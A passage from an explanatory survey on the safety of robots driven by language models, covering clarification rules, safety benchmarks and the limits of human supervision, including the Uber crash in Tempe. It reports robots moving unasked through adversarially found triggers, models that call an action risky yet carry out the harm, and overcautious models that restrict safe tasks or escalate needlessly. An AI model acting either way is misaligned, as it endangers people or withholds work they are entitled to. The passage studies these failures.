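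Voice systems may detect the relevant cues without using them. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) describes an experiment in which the systems could mostly recognise distress, fear or sarcasm when asked directly, but didn't act on it unprompted. A better microphone wouldn't help much with this problem, which supports the case for a separate decision step.

### When nobody asked

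Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, tested four commercial robots: the humanoids Unitree G1, AgiBot X2 and Booster K1, and the four-legged Unitree Go2. Across 133,400 runs in 44 settings, they searched for inputs that contained no request to move but still triggered a movement. They focus mainly on security, but several of their examples could happen without an attacker.

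On the G1, the search found reproducible triggers for 94% of the actions in the robot's catalogue. In a catalogue of 50 actions, that would mean 47 could start without a request. The figure doesn't measure how often the robot moves unasked during conversations.

The search was automated and persistent, and the team counted an action as reproducible if it recurred in at least one of six repeat trials, which is a lenient standard. The team was otherwise careful, first measuring each robot's default gestures so as not to mistake them for discoveries, and excluding movements that a robot planned but never performed. The study is therefore good evidence that unrequested movement is possible across most of one robot's repertoire. It doesn't give a rate for ordinary use, and its numbers can't be used to calculate one.

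These failures arise because a large language model interprets the conversation and a smaller layer converts its output into one of the robot's built-in skills. Huang and colleagues inspected the responses of Unitree robots and reverse-engineered the software that translates those responses into actions. They found that the language model sometimes wrongly interprets a remark as a request, as when a user mentions a place and the model issues a command to move forward. Sometimes it interprets the remark correctly but adds a goal the user did not express, as when somebody talks about music or a celebration and the robot starts to dance.

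In other cases the language model makes no mistake. A user asked the G1 for a short piece of code that contained the name of a punch. The model correctly treated this as a programming question and wrote the code. The translation layer ignored that context and matched the name to a motion in the robot's firmware, and the robot threw a punch.

Huang and colleagues trace these errors to a mismatch between the language model and the layer below it. Developers train the two separately and for different purposes, and nothing ensures that both interpret a sentence the same way. The language model handles an almost unlimited range of meanings, but the lower layer must map them to a short list of skills, so it assigns movements to some remarks that have nothing to do with movement.

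An unrequested movement can also bypass a confirmation step. The Go2 normally asks the user to confirm before it makes a sudden forward jump, which could hit a person standing in front of it. But it asks only if the language model detects a dangerous instruction. When the model detects none and the translation layer produces a jump anyway, the robot jumps without asking. If the designers had attached the confirmation to the jump itself, just before the motors, it should have caught the movement wherever it came from.

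### A bath, "nice and toasty"

In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 staffed partly by humanoids. The paper opens with the request "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." Even if the robot hears every word and the speaker is a resident who really wants a bath, the robot doesn't have enough information to run one safely.

"Toasty" doesn't specify a temperature, and the sentence leaves out most of what makes a bath safe. People leave these things out because a human helper would fill them in. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the similar example of a person who asks a robot to "clean the kitchen" and also expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, but wouldn't think to say so.

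Before the robot turns on a tap, it should have at least this information:

- On temperature, it needs to know what this resident means by "toasty" in degrees and the highest temperature that her care plan allows. It also needs a way to measure the mixed water in the tub, which may differ from the water at the tap.
- On the person, it needs to know who is asking and who will use the bath. It should know whether she can feel heat normally, get out without help and call somebody, and whether she may bathe alone. Something may also have changed since yesterday, such as her medication or a dressing on a wound.
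- On the order of steps, it should start with cold or mixed water, so that the tub never contains only scalding water. It should then stir and measure, and only after that tell the resident that the bath is ready. It must not add hot water while she is sitting in it.

Only one of these points, the meaning of "toasty", depends on the resident's taste. The robot should get the rest from her records, its own sensors or the staff. It shouldn't infer her condition from her voice. According to Language Log, when older adults read a script written for a child, most of the systems tested classified the speaker as a child. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests assistants that see and hear from the wearer's point of view, found that a voice can indicate that a user is vulnerable, but that models don't reliably change their safety behaviour in response.

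If a user asks a robot for "a nice, toasty bath", a useless clarifying question would be "You would like a nice, toasty bath, is that right?" She will say yes, which doesn't give the robot a temperature. "How hot would you like it?" is only slightly better, since she may answer "very".

Suppose her care plan allows bath water up to 40 degrees Celsius. The robot could usefully ask, "Last time you had it at 38 degrees. Would you like the same, or a little warmer at 40?" Either answer gives the robot a definite plan within the limit, and the comparison with last time helps a person who doesn't think about baths in degrees. The robot should not ask her whether it is safe for her to bathe alone. If her records don't settle that, it should ask a nurse.

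### Conformal prediction as a rule for asking

A robot that asked about every instruction would annoy people, so it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method called KnowNo. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes KnowNo as using conformal prediction to handle the uncertainty of language-model planners and requesting human help when that uncertainty is high.

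Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a shortlist of options, which contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. For a robot that takes requests, the standard version works like this:

1. Engineers collect N requests typical of the place where the robot will work. For each request, the planner lists several options and gives each a score between 0 and 1, and a person marks the right option.
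2. For each request they compute a calibration score, s = 1 − (the planner's score for the right option). A high s means that the planner gave the right option little credit.
3. They choose a tolerable error rate, ε, and sort the calibration scores from lowest to highest. The quantile, q, is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number.
4. When a new request arrives, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, it goes ahead. If more than one remains, it asks. If none remains, it should also stop and ask.

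If the engineers collect 99 requests and accept an error rate of 10%, they take the 90th lowest calibration score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.70, the threshold for keeping an option is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

Now the resident asks for her bath. The planner gives 0.45 to a bath at 38 degrees, 0.40 to a bath at 40 degrees, and 0.15 to heating the bathroom and running a lukewarm bath. Only the first two scores are above the 0.30 cutoff. Because two options remain, the robot uses the shortlist to ask whether she wants 38 or 40 degrees.

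This works because, if the new request comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, its calibration score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in a combined ranking. It lands in one of the lowest 90 positions at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the right option passes the threshold. This holds even if the planner's scores are poor, but the shortlists will then be longer and the robot will ask more questions.

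### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over all requests and does not apply to each kind separately. If baths make up 5% of requests, the robot could leave the right option off the shortlist for every bath request and still meet the guarantee, as long as it did well enough on everything else. Engineers could calibrate separately for baths, but they would need plenty of labelled bath requests.

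The 90% also does not apply to the actions the robot takes without asking. If the robot asks about 60 out of 100 requests and acts immediately on the other 40, all ten permitted errors could fall among those 40, and a quarter of the unchecked actions would then be wrong.

Long tasks make errors more likely. If giving a bath takes ten decisions, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. To get a guarantee that covers the whole task, engineers have to calibrate the system on complete baths rather than individual decisions.

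All of this also assumes that conditions stay the same after calibration. Engineers might calibrate the threshold on clear requests that staff typed in July, then deploy the robot in January among residents who mumble and feel the cold. A software update that changes the planner's scores can cause the same problem. The old threshold still produces shortlists, but nobody knows how often they contain the right option, and the basic method doesn't detect the problem.

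Mishearing can keep the rule from triggering. If the recogniser misses the "don't" in "don't run the bath yet", the planner may score one option so highly that the robot doesn't ask. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* makes this objection to KnowNo and similar methods. A robot can't always detect its own misunderstandings or object-recognition errors, and it won't ask for help when it can't. The paper instead proposes a simple button that lets the person prompt the robot to replan. The person then has to notice the error, which is reasonable for a dropped cup but works less well for hot water that nobody has touched yet.

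The rule also fails when every option is unsafe. If this resident must not bathe alone, 38 and 40 degrees are both unsafe. The planner's scores measure how well each option fits the request, so the robot would still offer her the choice, and her answer would look like approval of a dangerous plan. Designers can add "none of these" to the list, but this helps only if the planner detects the danger and scores that option highly. Benchmarks such as *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which the next section covers, test models' understanding of such risks.

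### The price of a question

Engineers can make the robot more cautious by lowering ε, but it will then ask more questions. With a threshold of 0.12 instead of 0.30, all three bath options would remain and the resident would have to choose one. With a threshold of 0.42, only the 38-degree bath would remain, and the robot would run it without asking, even though the planner gave that option a probability below 0.5.

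The basic rule also counts every error the same, whether the robot brings the wrong towel or scalds somebody. Latif and colleagues put the costs into the decision. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is what an authorised person wanted, G the benefit of a correct action, C the cost of a wrong one, and κ (kappa) the effort of answering a question. Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. Asking is worth G − κ, provided that the answer settles the matter. Acting is at least as good as asking when

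p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

Suppose G is 1 and κ is 0.2. If bringing the wrong towel does no harm, C is 0, and the robot should act once it is 80% sure. If a scald puts C at 99, the robot should act only when it is at least 99.8% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show why a robot with a single threshold will ask too many questions about towels or too few about baths.

The formula assumes that people hear the robot's questions correctly and answer them clearly, but Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes don't. A resident who has answered six questions since breakfast may well say yes to the seventh without listening. The robot has then used up some of her patience and learned nothing, and it may treat a guess as a confirmed instruction.

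Other recent work also treats asking for clarification as one of several choices. *CATWAY* (2026) proposes a cost-aware three-way decision for robots that uses a language model's calibrated confidence. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) tests whether planners correctly choose to execute a navigation request, ask for clarification or reject it. The best planner scored 84.95% overall, largely because of its results on ordinary requests. Conventional planners had difficulty with ambiguous requests, even when their plans looked plausible. The paper's own method prioritizes making a safe decision before execution over carrying out as many requests as possible.

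Tests of this kind need to penalise unnecessary questions, or an overcautious system will score well. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* points out that a voice system can look safe just by asking for clarification in most of the cases that call for caution. Latif and colleagues cite a benchmark for text-based agents that addresses this problem by pairing each task with a nearly identical one that the agent should not carry out. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always holds back fails every pair. The best of 17 leading models handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly.

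None of these scores measures the burden that the questions place on the people who have to answer them. Xiao and Cossovich have a study under ethics review that will examine how wheelchair users phrase requests and respond to clarification prompts. For now, a designer who uses the formula has to guess the value of κ, and the right value probably differs between a resident who enjoys the conversation and one who finds speaking tiring.

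## Ordinary requests that are dangerous in context

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital robot to take a jug of water to bed four. The robot identifies the speaker and knows which jug and bed she means, so it has no reason to ask for clarification. But the shortest route passes close to an infusion pump plugged into an extension block on the floor. If the jug tips there, water gets into live equipment that a patient depends on.

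An ordinary request can become dangerous because of the scene, the order of the steps, or who is present. A robot asked to heat a foil-wrapped piece of chicken risks starting a fire if it switches on the microwave before removing the foil. Moving a wheelchair into the corner is harmless if the chair is a spare, but it strands a patient who needs it to reach the toilet.

A robot can't identify dangerous requests from the room alone. *GuardianBench* (2026) pairs the same image with both safe and unsafe instructions. A robot that refused to act whenever it saw an extension block would fail the safe ones, and would also refuse to bring the patient a blanket. *CAPSafe* (2026) criticises earlier tests for checking only the final state of the room, which misses unsafe steps along the way. If the robot heats the chicken in its foil, nothing goes wrong, and it then removes the foil, the kitchen looks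 the same as if the robot had done everything right.

### Why forbidden words don't catch them

A filter that blocks words such as "poison" and "stab" would let all three of these requests through. It would also block a cook's request to stab a potato before baking it. Adding "water" to the list would prevent the robot from doing much of its job. A language model would recognize the potato request as harmless, but if it receives only the text of a request, it has no information about the extension block.

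In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) showed that a chatbot's judgment of a task can depend heavily on how the task is worded. They tested four chatbots available in December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat running Llama 2. They asked each chatbot to imagine controlling a robot with arms and to rate a list of tasks as acceptable or unacceptable, and as feasible or impossible. The list mixed 31 harmful tasks with chores such as making coffee.

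Copilot rated one harmful task acceptable, Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. They tended to reject a harm when the prompt named it, but accepted many more when the prompt only described the steps. For example, "collect credit cards" sounds less obviously wrong than "physical theft". The only harmful task that all four accepted was putting people's mobility aids in a corner, with no mention of the owners' permission. A cleaner might make the same request before mopping the floor.

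The same words can also be harmless in a different setting. In one task, the robot brings someone a photo and says that everything will be safe if they put $200 in its hand. In an office this sounds like blackmail, but Azeem and colleagues point out that in an art gallery it could be an ordinary sale.

They also tested how two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, responded to descriptions of the people present. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in a manufacturing task. When choosing whom to ask to cook dinner, it favoured non-disabled people over people with any of the disabilities tested. A robot needs to know when somebody can't see its arm coming so that it can warn them, but these models used such information to rank people.

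The study is limited because the chatbots filled in a table and never controlled a robot, and each prompt ran only once under each condition. A complete robot might do better, because its safety functions might stop a bad plan, or worse, because its cameras and motors can cause a good plan to fail. Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails even once, as engineers would with a critical aircraft part. That is a sensible rule for approving a product, but it doesn't show how often a robot would do harm. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the scores are out of date, but the researchers' advice is less dated. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports their warning that a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot in settings such as caregiving or manufacturing.

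### Refusing a command and planning a safe one

Refusal is the wrong response to most ordinary requests that are dangerous in context, because the person should still get what they asked for. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim et al., 2025) therefore tests refusal and planning separately. Its framework, SAFEL, uses a set of 942 written household scenarios called EmbodyGuard. In 541 of them, the command is openly malicious, such as heating a cat in a microwave, and the model should refuse. The remaining scenarios, roughly 400, are ordinary requests with a hidden hazard. The model should accept these and plan around the hazard, for example by unwrapping a sandwich before toasting it.

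In the three-part planning test, the model has to work out what state the room should end up in, then predict what each action requires and changes, and finally put the actions in order. Because the plans are in a formal planning language, software can step through them and find where one breaks a condition.

Son and colleagues tested 13 models. All 13 accepted every ordinary request, and all but the smallest refused between 83% and 99% of the malicious commands. Llama 3.2 3B had an almost perfect refusal record, rejecting 99.1% of the malicious commands, but it didn't produce a single safe plan. The best planner, OpenAI's o1, succeeded in 44.75% of cases, and GPT-4o in 41.75%.

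The most common fault was a missing step, which caused 34% of o1's plans to fail. The model would put the sandwich in the toaster and switch it on without planning to remove the wrapper. Some plans failed for reasons other than safety. About 12% of o1's plans broke the rules of the planning language, and without those its success rate would be 51%. The scoring also counted the omission of any necessary earlier action as a missing step, so some omissions may have made the plan impossible to carry out rather than dangerous.

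Both o1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. Their scores are now useful mainly as a warning about test design, because testing only for refusals would have placed a model that produced no safe plans near the top.

### Requests on a hospital ward

Clinical requests are harder to judge because a legitimate order and a dangerous one can use the same words. A doctor may need a patient's oxygen supply raised at once, but following the same request from a worried visitor could seriously harm the patient.

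*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models with 270 harmful instructions. Each model controlled a simulated robot with 11 skills, in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked the responses and planned actions against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models violated at least one principle in 54.4% of cases, but the rates for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This matters for hospitals because rules on patient data may push them towards models they can run themselves.

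Models were better at refusing instructions to steal supplies or smash equipment than instructions that resembled routine work, such as changing a device's settings or ignoring an alarm. Fine-tuning for medicine didn't reliably help. Of 14 medical models, only seven had a lower violation rate than the general model they came from.

Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every instruction as a harmless one, to check that the safer models weren't just refusing everything. The 72 models refused 11.9% of the harmless requests on average, with no clear link between safety and needless refusal. But within the Claude and Gemini families, the models with the fewest violations tended to refuse more harmless requests, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly cut the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also raised one small medical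 model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 7.0% to 96.3%.

The 54.4% doesn't measure errors on well-meant requests, because many of the instructions are openly cruel, such as one to push a patient out of bed. Others are labeled "harmful" although a doctor could properly give them, including one to raise the oxygen supply on a life-support machine. In those cases, a robot that checked with staff would do better than one that simply refused, but a test that only counts violations can't capture the difference.

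### Six possible responses

*EmbodiSafety*, from November 2026, gives models more responses to choose from. It contains 1,092 tasks based on a single image and 540 based on a sequence of two to eight images in which a job is already under way. The model must choose one response for each task. The last two responses in the table apply only to sequences.

| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
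| **Proceed** | The task is safe with the information available | Slice the cucumber on the board and put the slices in the bowl |
| **Refuse** | The goal itself is harmful | Lock a resident in her room |
| **Clarify** | The robot needs missing information before it starts | "Give him his tablets", with two men in view |
| **Constrain** | The goal is fine, but the robot must take specific precautions | Carry the jug with its lid on, by a route that avoids the extension block |
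| **Recover** | An attempt has failed without irreversible harm, and the robot can fix it | Regrip a beaker that has caught on the edge of its holder, lift it clear and try again |
| **Escalate** | Only a person can deal with the situation safely | Call a technician to a steriliser that is still locked after three attempts to open it |

The cucumber, the beaker and the steriliser come from the benchmark, and the other examples are illustrations.

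Each answer has to pass up to three checks. The first is whether the model chose the same response as the reference answer. The second is whether it identified the reason for caution, for instance that a blade is pointing towards the person who will take the knife. The third is whether it proposed a suitable next action, along with a useful question if it chose to clarify or concrete precautions if it chose to constrain. The second check doesn't apply when the right response is to proceed, because there is no risk to identify.

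The main score is the share of tasks in which a model gives the right response, identifies the risk, and handles it suitably. On single images, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right response in 72.6% of tasks, identified the risk in 95.8% of those, and handled it suitably in 80.7% of the tasks that passed both earlier checks, for a score of 56.1%. That was the highest score of the 16 existing models tested, and Claude also led on sequences with 61.5%.

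| | Correct in full: images / sequences | Accepted a harmful goal: images / sequences | Restricted a safe task: images / sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% / 61.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 49.2% / 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 55.8% / 57.2% | 0.4% / 1.3% | 41.7% / 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before safety training | 37.3% / 13.1% | 18.0% / 13.9% | 1.9% / 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after safety training | 52.2% / 27.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 17.4% / 71.9% |
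| A robot that always refuses | at most 25.5% / 14.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 100% / 100% |

The benchmark contains 357 requests with a harmful goal. Claude agreed to none of them and GPT-6 Astra agreed to about two, but Claude also restricted nearly half of the tasks it could have carried out safely. The bottom row shows why a low rate of accepting harmful goals isn't enough on its own.

"Restricted" covers every response except proceeding. A robot that carries a blanket more slowly than it needs to counts the same as one that refuses to bring it, although the patient would hardly notice the delay and would be cold without the blanket. So the 49.2% measures how often Claude was too cautious, but not how serious the consequences would be. Too much caution may also reduce safety. The factory workers in earlier sections went around barriers that got in the way of their jobs, and nurses may do the same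 with a robot that restricts half of their safe requests.

### Why spotting the risk isn't enough

Claude passed the risk check in 95.8% of the single-image cases where it had chosen the right response. It lost far more points on handling, especially when it had to set precautions. The same problem appeared in the sequences. GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to constrain a task and identified the risk in 107 sequences, but its handling failed in 29 of them (27.1%). Only the next action was wrong in 14 of these, only the precautions were inadequate in six, and both were at fault in nine. Claude correctly chose to constrain a task and identified the risk in 104 sequences, and its handling failed in 21 of them. When Claude correctly refused a harmful request in a sequence and identified the risk, its handling never failed.

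Refusing is easier than taking precautions because the robot only has to stop, and the same few sentences work for almost any harmful goal. To take precautions, it has to turn a general warning into a specific route, distance or order of steps that suits the room and its own body. A robot that plans to "be careful near the electrical equipment" has correctly identified the risk to the infusion pump, but that plan doesn't specify how far away to keep the jug.

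Recovering from a mistake is difficult for similar reasons. In the beaker example, a small model correctly chose to recover, but then tried to straighten the tilted beaker without first lifting it clear of the holder's edge, which could break the glass.

### What safety training gained and lost

*EmbodiSafety* also tests whether training can fix these problems. The researchers trained two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 40,016 examples of safe decisions. The larger one, with four billion parameters, improved from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% on sequences. It also stopped accepting harmful goals.

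The overall score for sequences combines gains on some kinds of cases with losses on others. The share of cases with full marks rose from 29.1% to 79.7% where the robot should have refused, from 1.1% to 41.1% where it should have asked a question, and from 9.4% to 52.8% where a person was needed. It fell from 43.9% to 15.8% on safe tasks, and from 17.2% to 2.0% on failures that the robot could have fixed itself. The overall score could still double because the sequences include 222 cases of the kinds that improved and only 156 of the kinds that got worse. Results on the remaining 162, which called for precautions, hardly changed.

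The clearest drawback of training was premature escalation. Afterwards, the model called for a human in 55.6% of the cases where it could have recovered alone, up from 7.1%. But it no longer tried to recover in cases that needed a person, which it had done 52.8% of the time before training. A hospital might accept that trade-off if a human were always free to help, but every needless call takes up a supervisor's attention (the next section covers supervisors' workload).

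The training data may explain part of this. Proceeding was the right answer in only 220 of the 10,073 training sequences, or about 2%, and a model trained on so few safe jobs is unlikely to learn that most jobs are safe. Proceeding was right for 27% of the single images, and the trained model restricted only 17.4% of the safe tasks in that format. This doesn't explain the needless handovers, because the training sequences included more recoveries than escalations. The model's accuracy at judging whether a failure was recoverable fell from 56.3% to 33.5% after training, which suggests it learned to hand over control but not when to do so.

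### How far the scores can be trusted

The pictures in *EmbodiSafety* come from a video generator, because staging real hazards would be dangerous. Reviewers removed frames that were blurred or hid an important object. A robot on a ward can't avoid such frames, so the models' scores are probably higher than they would be with a real camera. This is less of a problem for comparisons between models, since all were tested on the same pictures.

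Another weakness is that models can infer some of the answers from the wording alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on single images and 32.3% when it received only the instructions. A large part of the single-image score may therefore reflect how well a model understands the instructions rather than the scene. On sequences, it scored 57.4% with the full input and 22.2% with only the instructions, so those results are better evidence that it understood the scene.

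GPT-5 judged whether models had identified the risk and handled it well. It agreed with human experts on about 93% of 400 sampled responses, and when the researchers rescored five models with two other judges, no score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to separate Claude from the best open-weight model on sequences, which scored 26.9%, but not to settle first place, because Claude leads GPT-6 Astra on single images and GPT-5.5 on sequences by only about three tasks each. The figures for accepting harmful goals, restricting safe tasks and escalating too early don't depend on this judge, because they come from comparing the model's choice directly with the reference answer.

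These results depend on the reference answer being the only right one. Three experts who hadn't seen the reference answers relabelled 320 of the tasks, and accepted more than one response in 10% of the single images and 11.7% of the sequences. Most of these cases called for a question, a precaution or a recovery, so the benchmark probably marks some sensible answers in those categories as wrong. But the experts accepted an alternative for only 4–5% of safe tasks, so ambiguity can't explain why Claude restricted more than 40% of them. It also can't explain most of the premature escalation, because the experts accepted a second answer in only 15% of the recoverable cases.

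The scores may overstate how often requests are handled safely, because an answer passes if it covers at least half of the precautions in the reference. Suppose the reference for the jug lists a lid, a low speed, a different route and a minimum distance from the pump. A robot that fits the lid and slows down would pass, even if it then carried the water straight past the extension block.

The most serious limitation of *EmbodiSafety* is that it only has models write down what they would do and never checks whether they would actually do it.

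### When the model has to move the arm

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 household scenes for a simulated robot arm in which carrying out the instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. GPT-6 Astra said this was risky when they asked, but when they told it to close the door, it planned to keep clear of the cat and then hit the cat with the door.

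The same gap appeared in most of the 12 models that controlled the arm through simple movement commands. When asked directly, ten of them judged more than 87% of the dangerous instructions to be risky. When simply told to carry out the instructions, the 12 models together refused in 28.9% of attempts, caused harm in 37.5%, and failed for some other reason in the rest.

The researchers also tried rewording the instructions, which barely changed the overall harm rate. In the results for individual models, which come from the reworded versions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 23.8% of attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 26.0% and GPT-6 Astra in 39.2%. If a model accepts almost no harmful goals in a written test, that is therefore weak evidence that a robot will do little harm, particularly when the goal is as ordinary as closing a door.

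In 48.7% of the harmful attempts, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its notes. In another 26.2%, it mentioned one or the other without any sign of concern, as when a model decided to put something "just left of the baby". In 16.3%, the model recognised a danger and went ahead anyway. Two-thirds of Claude Fable 5.2's harmful attempts were of this last kind. In one, it placed medicine beside a baby and took care not to touch the baby, which guarded against a collision but not against the actual danger of poisoning. The notes are imperfect evidence because the models wrote them after choosing their actions, and a model may have registered a hazard without mentioning it.

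Reminding the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings reduced the harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%. Part of the problem may be that a model told to close a door focuses on the door and doesn't check for hazards as it would if asked directly about risk.

The harm rates don't transfer directly to homes. Chang and colleagues designed their dangerous tasks to have no safe way to finish, so refusal was the only right answer. In real life the robot could often move the cat first. Their simulator also doesn't simulate heat or breakage, so "harm" means objects reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

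Vision-language-action models tested in the same scenes almost never refrained from acting. Most caused little harm, but only because they failed at most tasks. After training on hazard-free demonstrations, one model, π0.5, completed more of the safe tasks and its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. A robot that causes little harm because it is unskilled may therefore cause more as its skills improve.

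## The limits of human supervision and remote operation

When a robot misses a hazard, as the models in those tests often did, the last protection may be a person who is supposed to step in. That person could be behind a steering wheel, on a hospital ward or monitoring the robot from another country. Whether they can prevent an injury depends largely on how closely they were already watching and how much time they have to react.

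### Two seconds and thirty metres

In a takeover, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the machine has to respond. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) covers 30 metres in two seconds. The table gives an illustrative breakdown of those two seconds, assuming that the person is already watching.

| Step | What can slow it down | Time | Distance covered |
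|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Looking elsewhere; no alert | 0.6 s | 9 m |
| Understand | Darkness; an alert that doesn't explain the problem | 0.5 s | 7.5 m |
| Decide | Several options, none of them rehearsed | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| Act | Hands or feet away from the controls | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| Wait for the machine | Slow brakes; a slow network | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| **Total** | | **2.0 s** | **30 m** |

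After the delay, the vehicle needs another 16 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, for a total of 46 metres. A hospital robot moving at one metre per second covers only two metres during the same delay, but that is enough to hit a patient standing one metre away.

### Why better automation makes worse supervisors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why it gets harder to hire alert, experienced people to supervise a machine as the machine improves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, where designers automated what they could and left the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator therefore had to deal with the rare, hard cases without the routine work that had provided practice.

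Physical skills fade without use, particularly timing and the sense of how far to move a control. An expert operator who has spent months only watching may be close to a beginner when they take over, just when something unusual is going wrong. Knowledge of how a plant behaves also becomes harder to recall. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

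A person who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. According to Bainbridge, manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone supervising a car may have two seconds to understand the situation before taking over.

Supervisors can also struggle to stay alert. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. This isn't an exact limit for supervising every robot, since a city street offers more to look at than a steady dial. But forcing people to pay attention is difficult. Plants used to make operators keep a log, and Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue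 in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that training, procedures and design can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed later research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a death in Tempe, Arizona. The studies cover air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring, and consistently find that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. People also notice a smaller share of failures when failures are rare. The NTSB calls the resulting lack of attention "automation complacency". The next section covers over-trust more generally.

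Making a robot more reliable can improve safety even if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose a robot fails 100 times a year and its supervisor catches 90 of the failures, leaving ten. If engineers cut the failures to ten and the supervisor, now bored, catches only half, five get through. The robot fails a tenth as often, but uncaught failures fall only by half. A company that assumed its supervisors would still catch 90% would expect one uncaught failure a year rather than five.

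### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one safety driver on board to supervise it, and approached her at about 44 mph (20 metres per second).

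The car's sensors detected her when she was more than 100 metres away. The NTSB used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds before impact | The automated driving system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
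| 2.6 | New classification: a bicycle, not on the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | The alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
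| 0.02 | The system disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The car was doing 39 mph when it hit her. The driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also ignored an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each new label for the woman erased the evidence that she was moving across the road.

Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over. If the danger remained, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within a set braking limit. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so once a crash became unavoidable, the car relied almost entirely on the driver.

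Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed perfect sensors, both of which favour the car, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

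The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the same stretch of road as the crash, about 23 minutes earlier.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to spot the woman and begin a response that prevented the crash. A driver who waited for the alert would have had only 0.2 seconds, in which the car travelled less than four metres, so the driver had to notice her without help to take over in time.

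### Who was watching the safety driver

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects to that ranking. He argues that the loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 uneventful trips around the same route, and that calling it "automation complacency" places the fault in the driver's mind.

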